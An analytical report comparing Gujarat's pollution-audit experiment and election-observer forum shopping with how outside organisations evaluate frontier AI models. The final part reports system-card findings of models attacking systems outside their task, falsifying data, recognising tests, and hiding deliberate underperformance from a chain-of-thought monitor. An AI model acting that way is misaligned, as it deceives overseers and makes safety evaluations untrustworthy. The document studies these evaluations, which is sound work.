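Gujarat, a state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Under the old system, auditors already needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and risked losing their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

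The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, unannounced;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

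The engineers also checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues for the study's funder, found that 73 per cent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing* relays another comparison by Greenstone, in which auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particle limit, when 59 per cent did.

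Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Some audit firms (nine in the first year and 15 in the second) worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, probably because accurate reports exposed them to the regulator's harshest penalties, including closure, which it reserves for readings far above the limit.

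A parallel trial increased government inspections from about two to four a year at randomly chosen plants. Inspectors cited more violations, but the preliminary estimate was that pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, and the true effect could have been zero. Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the several steps between an inspection and a penalty. The estimates are not precise enough to show that better audits do more than extra inspections.

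### What central payment did by itself

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors centrally, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a centrally paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. Checks would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if plants still chose them, since a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

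The higher fee is a further complication. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than under the old system. This was less than the extra cost of doing the work properly, about 26,000 rupees, but an auditor who continued to invent readings could have kept most of the increase. Other evidence suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately.

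Research money funded the pool, and the researchers assigned the auditors. A permanent scheme would need another source of funds and another body to assign auditors, and the plants could put pressure on that body. To isolate the effect of central payment, an experiment would need two groups with the same random assignment, fees and checks, one where the plants pay the auditors and one where the pool does.

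### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments randomised coordination between organisations. CODEO placed observers as a single coalition, and each plant in Gujarat had one auditor at a time. The advice to share station lists therefore rests on evidence of displacement and on arithmetic, not on a direct test. Researchers could test it by asking several observer groups to share their lists in randomly chosen districts and choose stations separately in the rest, then comparing total irregularities as well as those at observed stations.

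Ghana may also be a favourable case. Asunka and colleagues note that CODEO is professional and has a reputation for neutrality, and that the country has a lively press to publicise its findings. Observers with close ties to a party, or without a press to publicise their findings, may deter less.

Any lesson for AI evaluation is an inference from these experiments. A developer that knows which risks outsiders will test could concentrate its safety work on them and neglect the rest. This would resemble displacement, except that the developer's effort would move rather than the harm. Evaluators could make this harder by keeping some of their tests secret or choosing them at random.

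The Gujarat study is a closer parallel when a developer chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI did in its November 2026 agreements. It supports trying random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, but not a pooled fund alone. Repeat checks for AI evaluations would also be harder to design. Engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with standard methods, while AI evaluators' results also depend on how they elicit a model's capabilities. If a fund paid evaluators for matching a second team's findings, they would have a reason to copy that team's method, including its blind spots.

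## Cross-national studies of elections with several missions

A government that expects criticism of its election can choose who observes it, much as the Gujarat plants chose their own auditors, but it can also invite several missions and quote the most favourable one. Researchers cannot randomly assign missions to countries, so they have compared hundreds of elections to see which governments host several missions and what happens when the missions disagree.

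### Kelley's costs and benefits

In *The More the Merrier?*, the political scientist Judith Kelley (2009) examines what happens when no single organisation is in charge of election observation. She argues that having several organisations stops politics from blocking observation altogether, and that when they agree, their consensus gives more weight to each of them and to the standards they promote. But because they have different biases, capabilities and standards, they can also become rivals or contradict one another outright.

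Governments can exploit these differences through forum shopping. In a passage quoted by the blog Election Updates, Kelley argued that they have more room to do this when more organisations are available.

Daxecker and Schneider, in *Election Monitoring*, give an example of each outcome. In Kazakhstan in 2004, the OSCE and the Council of Europe reported serious irregularities, while the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) found only minor shortcomings. On its website, the Kazakh electoral commission quoted the head of the CIS mission at length, along with the more favourable passages from the other two missions' reports. The official result stood and no mass protests followed. In Peru in 2000, all three missions condemned the election, widespread protests followed, and President Alberto Fujimori eventually resigned. Daxecker and Schneider admit that the two cases are anecdotal, and the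 countries differed in many other ways.

A government can also keep critics out. Before Zimbabwe's 2000 election, Robert Mugabe's government limited the size of missions and refused to accredit some groups, according to ACE Project. The missions that observed the 2002 presidential election disagreed about it. EISA and the Commonwealth were highly critical, the West African bloc ECOWAS praised the election, and SADC's view was somewhere in between, according to Kelley's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2012).

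### The arithmetic of forum shopping

Suppose that five missions observe a seriously flawed election, and that each independently endorses it with probability 0.3 and otherwise criticises it. The chance that at least one endorses it is then 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 per cent.

| Missions | At least one criticises | At least one endorses | All criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 49% |
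| 3 | 97% | 66% | 34% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 17% |

When more missions observe an election, at least one will almost certainly report its flaws, but another will probably deny them. A government that knows the organisations' records can get that denial by inviting just one that always approves.

One mission's endorsement should not cancel another's criticism. Suppose that half of all comparable elections are seriously flawed, and that missions criticise 70 per cent of flawed elections and wrongly condemn 5 per cent of sound ones. After one critical verdict, the probability of serious flaws is 93 per cent. If a second mission with the same error rates independently endorses the election, the probability falls to 82 per cent. If the second mission endorses every election, its verdict adds no information and the probability stays at 93 per cent.

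Kelley's data support giving more weight to criticism. She coded documents from more than 600 missions between 1975 and 2004 and found that many missions were too lenient, but found no evidence that any organisation had invented allegations of fraud. She therefore thinks the most critical verdict is usually the most credible. However, few voters know the missions' records well enough to weigh their verdicts this way, and a government that quotes a friendly mission has no reason to help them.

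### Which governments host a mix

According to Daxecker and Schneider, fewer than 20 per cent of observed elections before 1990 had more than one mission, but the share later rose above 60 per cent. They expected governments with the most to fear from a single bad report to invite both strict and lenient missions. In data from 1980 to 2004, they found that leaders with a history of flawed elections were more likely to host such a mix, as were countries that depended heavily on foreign aid. Donors often require observation, so a leader who needs their money may be unable to refuse a strict mission but can still add a lenient one.

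This is risky, because an extra mission may join the critics, as in Peru. Daxecker and Schneider suggest that an obviously friendly mission can also look like a sign of weakness, though desperate leaders may accept that risk.

Azerbaijan's government has used the strategy extensively. A few Western organisations observed the country's elections in 1998 and 2000. The government began inviting the CIS and other new groups in 2003, and by 2013 it was hosting more than 20 observer groups, according to *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023).

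Some researchers call the most compliant organisations "zombie" monitors. According to a count by Bush, Cottiero and Prather, cited in *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026), such groups were observing about as many elections by 2020 as the established high-quality organisations. The share of national elections with at least one low-quality mission rose from about 23 per cent in 2000 to 39 per cent in 2020, while the number with a high-quality mission changed little.

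These figures depend on a rough definition of quality. One version of the count classes organisations as low-quality if they have not endorsed the Declaration of Principles, which is true of 107 of 141 organisations. Another classes them as low-quality if they usually publish no final report, or only a very short one. Neither version measures whether a mission's verdict was right, so an honest but badly organised mission can fall into the same category as a propaganda exercise.

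In the count, low-quality missions were especially common in countries with close ties to Russia and in members of authoritarian regional organisations. A country's own level of democracy was a weaker predictor, which complicates the idea that dictators invite such missions simply to get praise. Democratic South Africa, for example, has hosted SADC missions, which are low-quality by the count's criteria. Some governments may invite a mission because they belong to the organisation that sends it, whether or not they have anything to hide.

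Voters may find it hard to tell the missions apart. *Mimicking Democracy Promotion*, published by E-International Relations, reports that CIS observers usually claim to use ODIHR's methodology. One OSCE interviewee joked that if ODIHR's observers started wearing special hats, CIS observers would wear them on their next mission. Politically biased observers may also hold impressive posts. *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers* (2026), from the European Platform for Democratic Elections, identifies 29 current or former representatives of election authorities who took part in such observation in the OSCE region between March 2024 and October 2025.

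When strict organisations stay away from a bad election to avoid legitimising it, these groups may be the only observers left, as Kelley warned in 2012. The EU and the United Nations refused to observe Cambodia's 2018 election, from which the government had excluded the main opposition party. According to Morrison and colleagues, the government then hosted members of parliament from right-wing populist parties in Europe and presented them to the press as "EU observers".

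### Protest after split verdicts

The most detailed study of disagreement is a 2023 working paper by Morrison, Savun, Donno and Davutoglu. It uses data on 43 observer organisations, 26 intergovernmental and 17 non-governmental. The sample covers 504 elections for national leaders between 1990 and 2012, in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies at the time. International missions observed 328 of these elections. The published version, *Competing judgments* (Morrison, Donno and colleagues, 2024), reaches the same conclusions for the same countries and years, but the detailed figures here are from the working paper.

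Each mission's verdict is classed as approval, mixed or outright disapproval. An election has a split verdict if at least one mission approved of it and at least one rejected it outright. Among elections that at least one mission criticised, 46 per cent of those since 1990 had split verdicts, as did 55 per cent of those since 2000. In the sample for the statistical analysis, the figure was 44 per cent. Among all elections with several missions, it was only 9 per cent, because missions seldom reject an election outright.

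The researchers then counted contentious events, such as protests and violent clashes, from three to 30 days after each election. They adjusted for experts' ratings of the election's quality, contention before the vote, the number of missions, the level of democracy, income and civil conflict. For an otherwise average election with two missions, the model predicts about 12 events after unanimous criticism and fewer than two after a split verdict.

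The same model implies about two events if neither mission rejects the election. A single endorsement therefore appears to offset the whole effect of a rejection, far more than it would offset for the careful reader in the earlier example. Morrison and colleagues explain this partly by coordination. People are more willing to protest if they expect others to join them, and a clear, unanimous verdict helps create that expectation. A split verdict could weaken it even among people who still believe the election was fraudulent.

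The effect varies between models. The percentages and intervals in the following table are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Comparison | Elections | Fewer events after a split verdict | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 328 | 90% | 63% to 97% |
| Adjusted for fixed differences between countries | 328 | 80% | 39% to 93% |
| More control variables | 289 | 77% | 40% to 91% |
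| Elections with several missions matched to those with one | 119 | 99% | 92% to 99.9% |
| Including elections without missions | 504 | 73% | 5% more to 93% fewer |

All five estimates are in the same direction, but a fall of 99 per cent is hard to believe and suggests that a few unusual elections strongly influence the results.

### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

The summary statistics imply that missions rejected only about 32 of the 504 elections outright, and that about 14 of those had split verdicts. The central comparison is therefore between these roughly 14 elections and the other 18. One election in the wider sample had 170 contentious events. If it was among the 18, it alone added more than nine events to their average.

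"Unanimous criticism" is also a loose description of those 18 elections. It covers any election that at least one mission rejected and none approved, even if there was only one mission or the other missions gave mixed verdicts.

Governments choose whom to invite, so elections with split verdicts may have differed from those with unanimous criticism before any mission reported. A government with enough influence to attract a friendly mission may also be better at preventing protests. Morrison and colleagues address this by controlling for censorship and repression. Their matching procedure helps less, because it matches elections with several missions to elections with one, rather than matching split verdicts to unanimous criticism. If governments instead invite friendly missions when they expect large protests, the bias runs the other way, and the true effect of a split verdict is stronger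 than the estimate.

The seriousness of the fraud is harder to rule out as an explanation. A lenient mission might endorse a moderately flawed election but not a blatantly stolen one, and the stolen election would provoke more protest whatever the observers concluded. The experts' quality ratings should capture some of this difference, but the experts may have taken the missions' verdicts into account.

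*Do International Election Monitors Increase or Decrease Opposition Boycotts?* (Kelley, 2011) matched similar elections and found that reputable monitors made boycotts less likely. In the raw data, opposition parties boycotted more than twice as often when international monitors were present, but Kelley argues that this comparison is misleading because monitors tend to go to troubled elections, where boycotts are likely anyway.

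The verdicts in Morrison and colleagues' data come from newspapers, news agencies and broadcasts rather than the missions' own reports. The researchers see this as an advantage, since few voters read the reports. But news coverage is selective. In Belarus, for example, state-controlled media gave more publicity to the CIS's praise of the 2001 election than to the OSCE's condemnation. If censorship also kept some protests out of the news, a split verdict could appear to have reduced protests when they had only gone unreported.

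The choice of source may change how often missions seem to condemn elections. Kelley, who coded the missions' own documents, found that nearly 18 per cent of monitored elections were condemned by at least one organisation. In Morrison and colleagues' media data, the figure is about 10 per cent, even though they left out liberal democracies. The two datasets also differ in the periods they cover and the definitions they use, so the choice of source does not necessarily explain the gap. Neither source measures election quality directly, and Daxecker and Schneider caution scholars against relying too heavily on observer reports as independent evidence.

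The researchers' count of protests includes violence as well as peaceful demonstrations, so a lower count does not mean that the election was worse or that democracy suffered. They acknowledge that a reduction may be welcome in the short term, but they worry more that split verdicts may help authoritarian governments survive in the long term.

Kelley's 2012 figures come closer to measuring the quality of elections. She rated an organisation as high-quality if it criticised at least half of the highly problematic elections it observed.

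| Monitors present | Acceptable elections | Elections with a change of power |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 61% | 35% |
| Low-quality | 49% | 15% |
| None | 48% | 12% |

Low-quality monitors appeared to make little difference. But these are simple comparisons, and strict organisations may have gone to countries where change was already more likely. The figures also do not show whether a friendly mission reduces the benefit of a strict one at the same election.

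### Survey experiments in Turkey, Kenya and the United States

Morrison and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the verdicts. In December 2022 they recruited 583 people in Turkey through Facebook advertisements and described a presidential election ten years in the future. In this scenario, either the ruling AK Party or the opposition won by one percentage point, and the loser alleged fraud. Some participants read that both the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States had condemned the election. The rest read that one organisation had condemned it and the other had found it free and fair, with the roles assigned at random.

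Participants then rated their agreement with six statements on a five-point scale.

| Statement | Effect of a split verdict, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The election was free and fair | +0.23 | −0.02 to +0.48 |
| The rightful candidate won | +0.22 | −0.02 to +0.46 |
| The losers would be right to organise protests | −0.34 | −0.59 to −0.09 |
| I would consider joining protests | −0.34 | −0.59 to −0.09 |
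| Threats would be justifiable | −0.02 | −0.20 to +0.16 |
| Vandalism would be justifiable | −0.13 | −0.29 to +0.03 |

The split verdict clearly reduced support for protest, but its effect on whether people thought the election was free and fair is less certain. That effect fell to 0.17 points after the researchers adjusted for chance differences between the groups. The winner's identity had a larger effect than the observers did, with an AK Party victory raising willingness to join protests by 0.93 points.

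Only 14 per cent of the participants supported the AK Party, while its leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had won about 53 per cent of the vote in 2018. The results therefore apply mainly to opposition supporters. These supporters may be unusually responsive to observers' verdicts, since research by Bush and Prather, discussed in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 16-30* (2025), found that beliefs change after such verdicts mainly among the losing side's supporters.

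The design also changes two things at once, because a split verdict has one fewer critic and one more endorsement than unanimous criticism. A government deciding whether to invite a friendly mission usually cannot remove a critical one, so it would need to know whether having both missions leaves it better off than having the critical mission alone.

Özkaraca and Pratt ran two preregistered experiments about a disputed Kenyan election. Among roughly 1,000 Kenyan citizens, a critical observer report lowered trust in the election, and a government rebuttal that cited a friendly mission did not restore it. Among about 200 current and former US foreign policy officials, citing the friendly mission did restore some trust. A direct attack on the critical observers provoked a backlash in the officials' policy preferences, but citing the friendly mission did not.

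Kenyans heard about the endorsement through a government rebuttal, which may have made it less persuasive than the direct reports in the Turkish experiment. The two countries also differ politically, and the Kenyan study is still a draft. The experiments suggest that a friendly verdict can reduce the political damage from criticism, though not among every audience. Foreign officials who decide on aid might be easier to influence than citizens who lived through the election.

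### When a dissenting mission is sincere

Missions can honestly disagree because they judge different things. After Uganda's 2016 election, the African Union and two other African organisations concluded that the polls had been peaceful and had met minimum standards, while EU observers criticised the intimidating atmosphere. An orderly election day can follow an unfair campaign, so each side could have accurately described what it considered most important. Several regional organisations also lack the staff and money for a long mission, which makes them more likely to miss manipulation before the vote.

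Voters may trust a regional mission more than others. In a survey experiment in Tunisia by Bush and Prather, cited by Morrison and colleagues, most citizens considered observers from the Arab League more credible than those from European organisations. The League's members were all autocracies, so this trust is little evidence of whether its verdicts were accurate. But excluding such missions could make observation less persuasive to the country's own voters.

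Western organisations have biases of their own. The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections* (2018) describes a study of more than 600 elections in 138 countries. The study found that Western observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than in elections of the same quality elsewhere. Kavakli and Kuhn argue in *Dangerous Contenders* that monitors are more tolerant of fraud against groups that their sponsors consider dangerous, such as Islamist parties. A government can therefore seek out lenient monitors among respected organisations too.

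An organisation's record is a better guide to its sincerity than its region. EISA, which is based in Africa, condemned Zimbabwe's 2002 election, and Morrison and colleagues note that the Asian Network for Free Elections often publishes detailed criticism. If an organisation has rejected flawed elections before, its endorsement of an election that others condemn deserves attention.

Missions that criticise an election may sometimes be wrong. The Organization of American States, which Kelley rated as high-quality, alleged serious irregularities in Bolivia's 2019 vote count and helped bring about President Evo Morales's removal from office. Later analyses questioned the statistics behind the allegation. If those analyses are right, a second mission that checked the same figures and publicly disagreed would have served Bolivia better.

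## Which organisations evaluate which risks in frontier AI

Each election observer mission publishes its own statement, so readers can compare what the missions observed and concluded. Most outside evaluations of AI models instead reach the public through the developer's system card, so the developer keeps the main record of who evaluated its models.

### 519 evaluations in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, traced the 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves, an average of almost five per card. The rest, about 166, average roughly two per card.

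The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Most of the funding for outside evaluation comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Researchers found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated by chance.

That is a low bar because funders differ in size, so funding in almost any field would look more concentrated than if it were allocated by lottery. The result also does not show that funders influence findings. The map depends on what evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer's payment were undisclosed, evaluators would look more independent than they are. Funding would also look more concentrated than it is if small donors were undisclosed.

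The distinction between internal and external evaluation is also unclear. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* points out that developing an evaluation and conducting it are sometimes hard to separate. For instance, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote a set of 322 virology questions, but OpenAI ran the test and reported the score.

### Who tested the newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by five named outside organisations and four unnamed ones. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that external testing agreed with the company's finding on AI research ability, but does not name the tester. According to Mowshowitz, METR was the evaluator for Claude Mythos 5.2.

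In the table, a "checkpoint" is a saved version of a model, a "chain of thought" is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and "classifiers" are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Risk examined | Version | Access and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Attacks outside the assigned task; sabotage of safety research | Not stated | Chain of thought; time not stated |
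| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Whether overseers can follow the model's reasoning | Not stated | Chain of thought; "limited" time |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final | Three days, two of them with high-volume access and a visible chain of thought |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biological capability | Pre-release checkpoint, and one that does not refuse | Classifiers off; time not stated |
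| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biological safeguards | Safeguards on | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Cyberattack capability | Not stated | Sandbox without public internet; time not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Harmful instructions hidden in what the model reads | Safeguards on | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) | Not stated | Feedback on which safeguard blocked a request; time not stated |
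| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not named in the summary | AI research ability | Not stated | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | AI research ability | Early version | Not stated |

OpenAI published the Astra results in its own card. The card does not specify payment terms or whether the evaluators could change the wording or publish separately. METR disclosed more about its earlier evaluation of GPT-5, which it conducted under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report, and METR said no other report on its website had needed such approval.

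The Astra card's main headings yield 12 areas of risk.

| Outside evaluators reported | Areas |
|---|---|
| None (6) | Disallowed content; users under 18; mental health; health advice; factual errors; AI self-improvement |
| One (4) | Hidden instructions; ability of overseers to follow the reasoning; biological and chemical capability; cyber capability |
| Two or more (2) | Misaligned behaviour; jailbreaks |

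These numbers depend on how the risks are divided. SecureBio tested biology, so listing chemistry separately would add a seventh area without an outside evaluator. The card also has no headings for effects on the environment or labour. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 developers' release reports with 248 outside sources and found that developers' reporting on such subjects was sparse and often superficial.

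Five of the six areas without an outside evaluator concern everyday use. For several of these, OpenAI builds its tests from real user conversations, which outsiders normally cannot see. The sixth is AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of better AI. OpenAI's tests for it included programming tasks for its own hardware and 41 bugs from its own research experiments, so an outsider could not repeat them without confidential material.

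In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the High threshold for self-improvement. Mowshowitz notes that in November it concluded that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached the threshold, and released it. The September decision, which rested on internal tests, was therefore close to the threshold. METR's work on Anthropic's models suggests that outsiders can examine this risk if a developer lets them.

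### How the division comes about

Specialisation explains much of the division of coverage in the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few private evaluators, including METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, many of which concentrate on particular risks, and a few government agencies. SecureBio employs biologists and Irregular employs security researchers, so neither could easily take over the other's tests.

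Secrecy can also affect who evaluates which risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, considers outside assessment especially helpful where testing involves highly specialised or classified matters. Government institutes are the natural choice for classified work. But secrecy does not obviously explain AISI's share of the Astra tests, since sabotage and readable reasoning are not classified subjects. Public cards may omit classified tests.

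Few organisations can do these evaluations, and developers release models close together. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released seven models in ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Even if Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 count as one model, one team would need 18 working days to give each of the six models the three days that Apollo had for Astra, and most of those days would fall in the same few weeks before release.

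The developer still decides whom to invite. OpenAI's safety framework provides for outside evaluation of a model's dangerous capabilities if the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this passage, gave OpenAI 25 per cent for its commitments on third-party replication. The Frontier Model Forum also describes developers as choosing when, and how deeply, to involve outsiders.

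Although each evaluator has a subject, the Astra card describes no agreed plan among them. Such a plan would set out the risks, who evaluates each one, and which ones need a second evaluation. Each evaluator worked with OpenAI, and only OpenAI could see how all the work was divided. An evaluator who noticed that nobody was testing self-improvement had no evident way to assign the job to anyone. Non-disclosure agreements may even prevent evaluators from comparing what they have been asked to do.

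For the same reason, a developer can do some forum shopping even if it chooses only strict evaluators, by inviting specialists for some risks and nobody for others.

### Useful overlap and duplication

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessment three purposes:

- confirmation, which checks how the developer tested the model and whether its evidence supports its conclusions;
- robustness, which examines the same safety claim by a different method;
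- supplementation, which adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

When outside organisations supplement a developer's own tests, they mainly widen the range of what is tested. SecureBio's virology questions, for example, let OpenAI test its models on virology without needing its own virologists.

Organisations overlap deliberately when one checks another's results. OpenAI and SecureBio both gave Astra the virology questions. OpenAI reported a score of 55.8 per cent, or 63.1 per cent if refusals count as correct answers. SecureBio excluded refusals and reported 57.8 per cent. Applying SecureBio's rule to OpenAI's figures gives about 60 per cent, so the two results roughly agree. A different checkpoint or ordinary variation between runs could explain the remaining difference. This repetition supports OpenAI's arithmetic and its account of how it ran the test, but it doesn't show whether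 the questions measure the ability to build a weapon.

Reviewing a method can reveal faults that rerunning it would repeat. In one protein test, a model had to find the true match among five candidates without being told how many were true. OpenAI found from transcripts that some interim checkpoints had worked out the number from a label containing "single_true". An outsider who ran the same files would have given the model the same clue. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because of this.

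The most valuable overlap in the card was in robustness. OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task by setting very difficult hacking problems and planting an easier, forbidden target nearby. Astra never attacked that target, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55 per cent of cases at its highest setting. AISI tested much the same behaviour by simulating a hard cybersecurity test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering them malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500.

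A second evaluator using OpenAI's planted target would probably also have found a reassuring zero. AISI's result is uncertain too, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may behave differently when it believes they are real. Still, AISI's result shows that the model's behaviour depended heavily on the situation, which OpenAI's test alone had not revealed.

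A second test is duplication when it repeats the first and neither the method nor the result is in doubt. The Forum's three purposes help to identify such cases, but they describe what assessment does for a developer's existing safety process. They do not cover who should look for a risk that the developer has not listed, though an assessor free to choose its method might find one by chance.

### What access allows an evaluator to find

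Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The paper proposes three levels of access and matches each to one of the standards that the Code accepts as appropriate.

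| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: questions and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | Minor updates, low-risk models | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal data | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: full internal data and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result | "More innovative" |

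The match with the Code is their own interpretation. If it is right, a developer could give evaluators the lowest of the three access levels and still meet a standard called best practice.

"Grey-box" access means different things in different sources. OpenAI describes the access of its four jailbreak testers as "grey-box" because they could see which safeguard had blocked a request. Charnock and colleagues use the term for access to parts of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. By their definition, even SecureBio's work with a version of the model that does not refuse requests was black-box, and none of the outside access described in the Astra card clearly went beyond that.

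Limited time makes rare behaviour hard to find. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. AISI tested for sabotage of safety research and found none. These results need not conflict. If a behaviour occurs in 0.17 per cent of runs, an evaluator with 100 runs has a 16 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and needs about 1,760 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Apollo could do 10,000 runs because it had high-volume access. Evaluators also need time to design tests and correct mistakes, which extra runs cannot replace. AISI did not complete its planned tests of whether Astra's reasoning remains readable when it works as an agent, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

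The card also describes two cases in which OpenAI found more than its outside testers did. In one, the four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that drew out help with exploiting software. OpenAI then fixed these jailbreaks. It explains that its own testers could see the chain of thought and the internal safeguard rules, and that one part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips. The firms may also have tested after some of the fixes, so access is only part of the likely explanation.

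The other case is cyberattack capability. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts let Astra work on a widely used browser for 41 hours, with web access and help from up to 64 copies, and it produced a working attack on the official release. The targets differed, and the definitions of "hardened" may have differed too. But a reader with only Irregular's results would have had less reason to expect OpenAI's Critical rating of the model for cybersecurity.

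More access to the chain of thought may not be enough to detect deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because OpenAI prompted this behaviour, the result is not evidence that Astra underperforms unprompted. It does make a low score and innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, and an evaluator with black-box access often has nothing else. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to internal data makes such testing more reliable.

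That access adds to the risk of leaks and could let an evaluator work out details of the model's design. Supervising the work also takes up the developer's staff time. Evaluators who serve several developers could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries, such as restricted accounts and on-site document rooms, can probably control these risks.

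### Experience and dependence

Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI and has also been an evaluation partner of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Apollo and AISI both tested an earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. They had less than a week to test it, according to Charnock and colleagues.

The favourable explanation for such repeat work is that evaluators improve with experience. OpenAI says that its jailbreak testers have become familiar with its policies and safeguards over several launches and have refined their attacks. A newcomer given three days to test a model might spend the first learning how the testing system works. An evaluator who knows several developers' models can also notice when one model behaves oddly.

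But the developer also learns the tester's methods. OpenAI asks its testers for records of their attacks so that it can reproduce them and fix the weaknesses they exploit, and it checks each new model against known jailbreaks. This is sensible engineering, but it gradually makes a returning tester's old techniques stop working. If a returning tester finds no problems, the model may resist attacks in general or only that tester's attacks.

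Dependence on developers for money or access is a separate concern. An evaluator that wants to test a developer's next model has a reason not to offend that developer, even if it receives no payment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites the collapse of Enron to argue that financial dependence undermines oversight, and adds that philanthropic support is unpredictable and insufficient. Gray Swan says it funds its public rankings itself. It also tested Astra for OpenAI's card, which does not state who paid for that work. Two months later, four OpenAI models led Gray Swan's public ranking for not gaming tests, according to UA.News.

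The Astra card has some evidence against the worst suspicion, that evaluators write to please the developer. Apollo found that the model mentioned being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one high setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo therefore warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence of good alignment, and OpenAI published the warning. AISI's account of simulated attacks was no more flattering.

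Even so, readers see results only from evaluators the developer invited. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that developers can use their control over access and system card contents to promote alarming results that suit them. Evaluators are then suspected of collaborating in a publicity campaign, which makes their results a weaker basis for policy. On this view, an alarming finding in a system card does not prove the evaluator's independence either, because a claim of dangerous capability can also serve as advertising.

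A fair test would give a regular evaluator and a newcomer equal access to the same model version and compare what they found. The Gujarat researchers could detect dishonest auditors because engineers repeated the readings. AI evaluation seldom has a second measurement like this, so nobody can tell how much of the regular evaluators' record reflects skill rather than caution.

### What a system card leaves out

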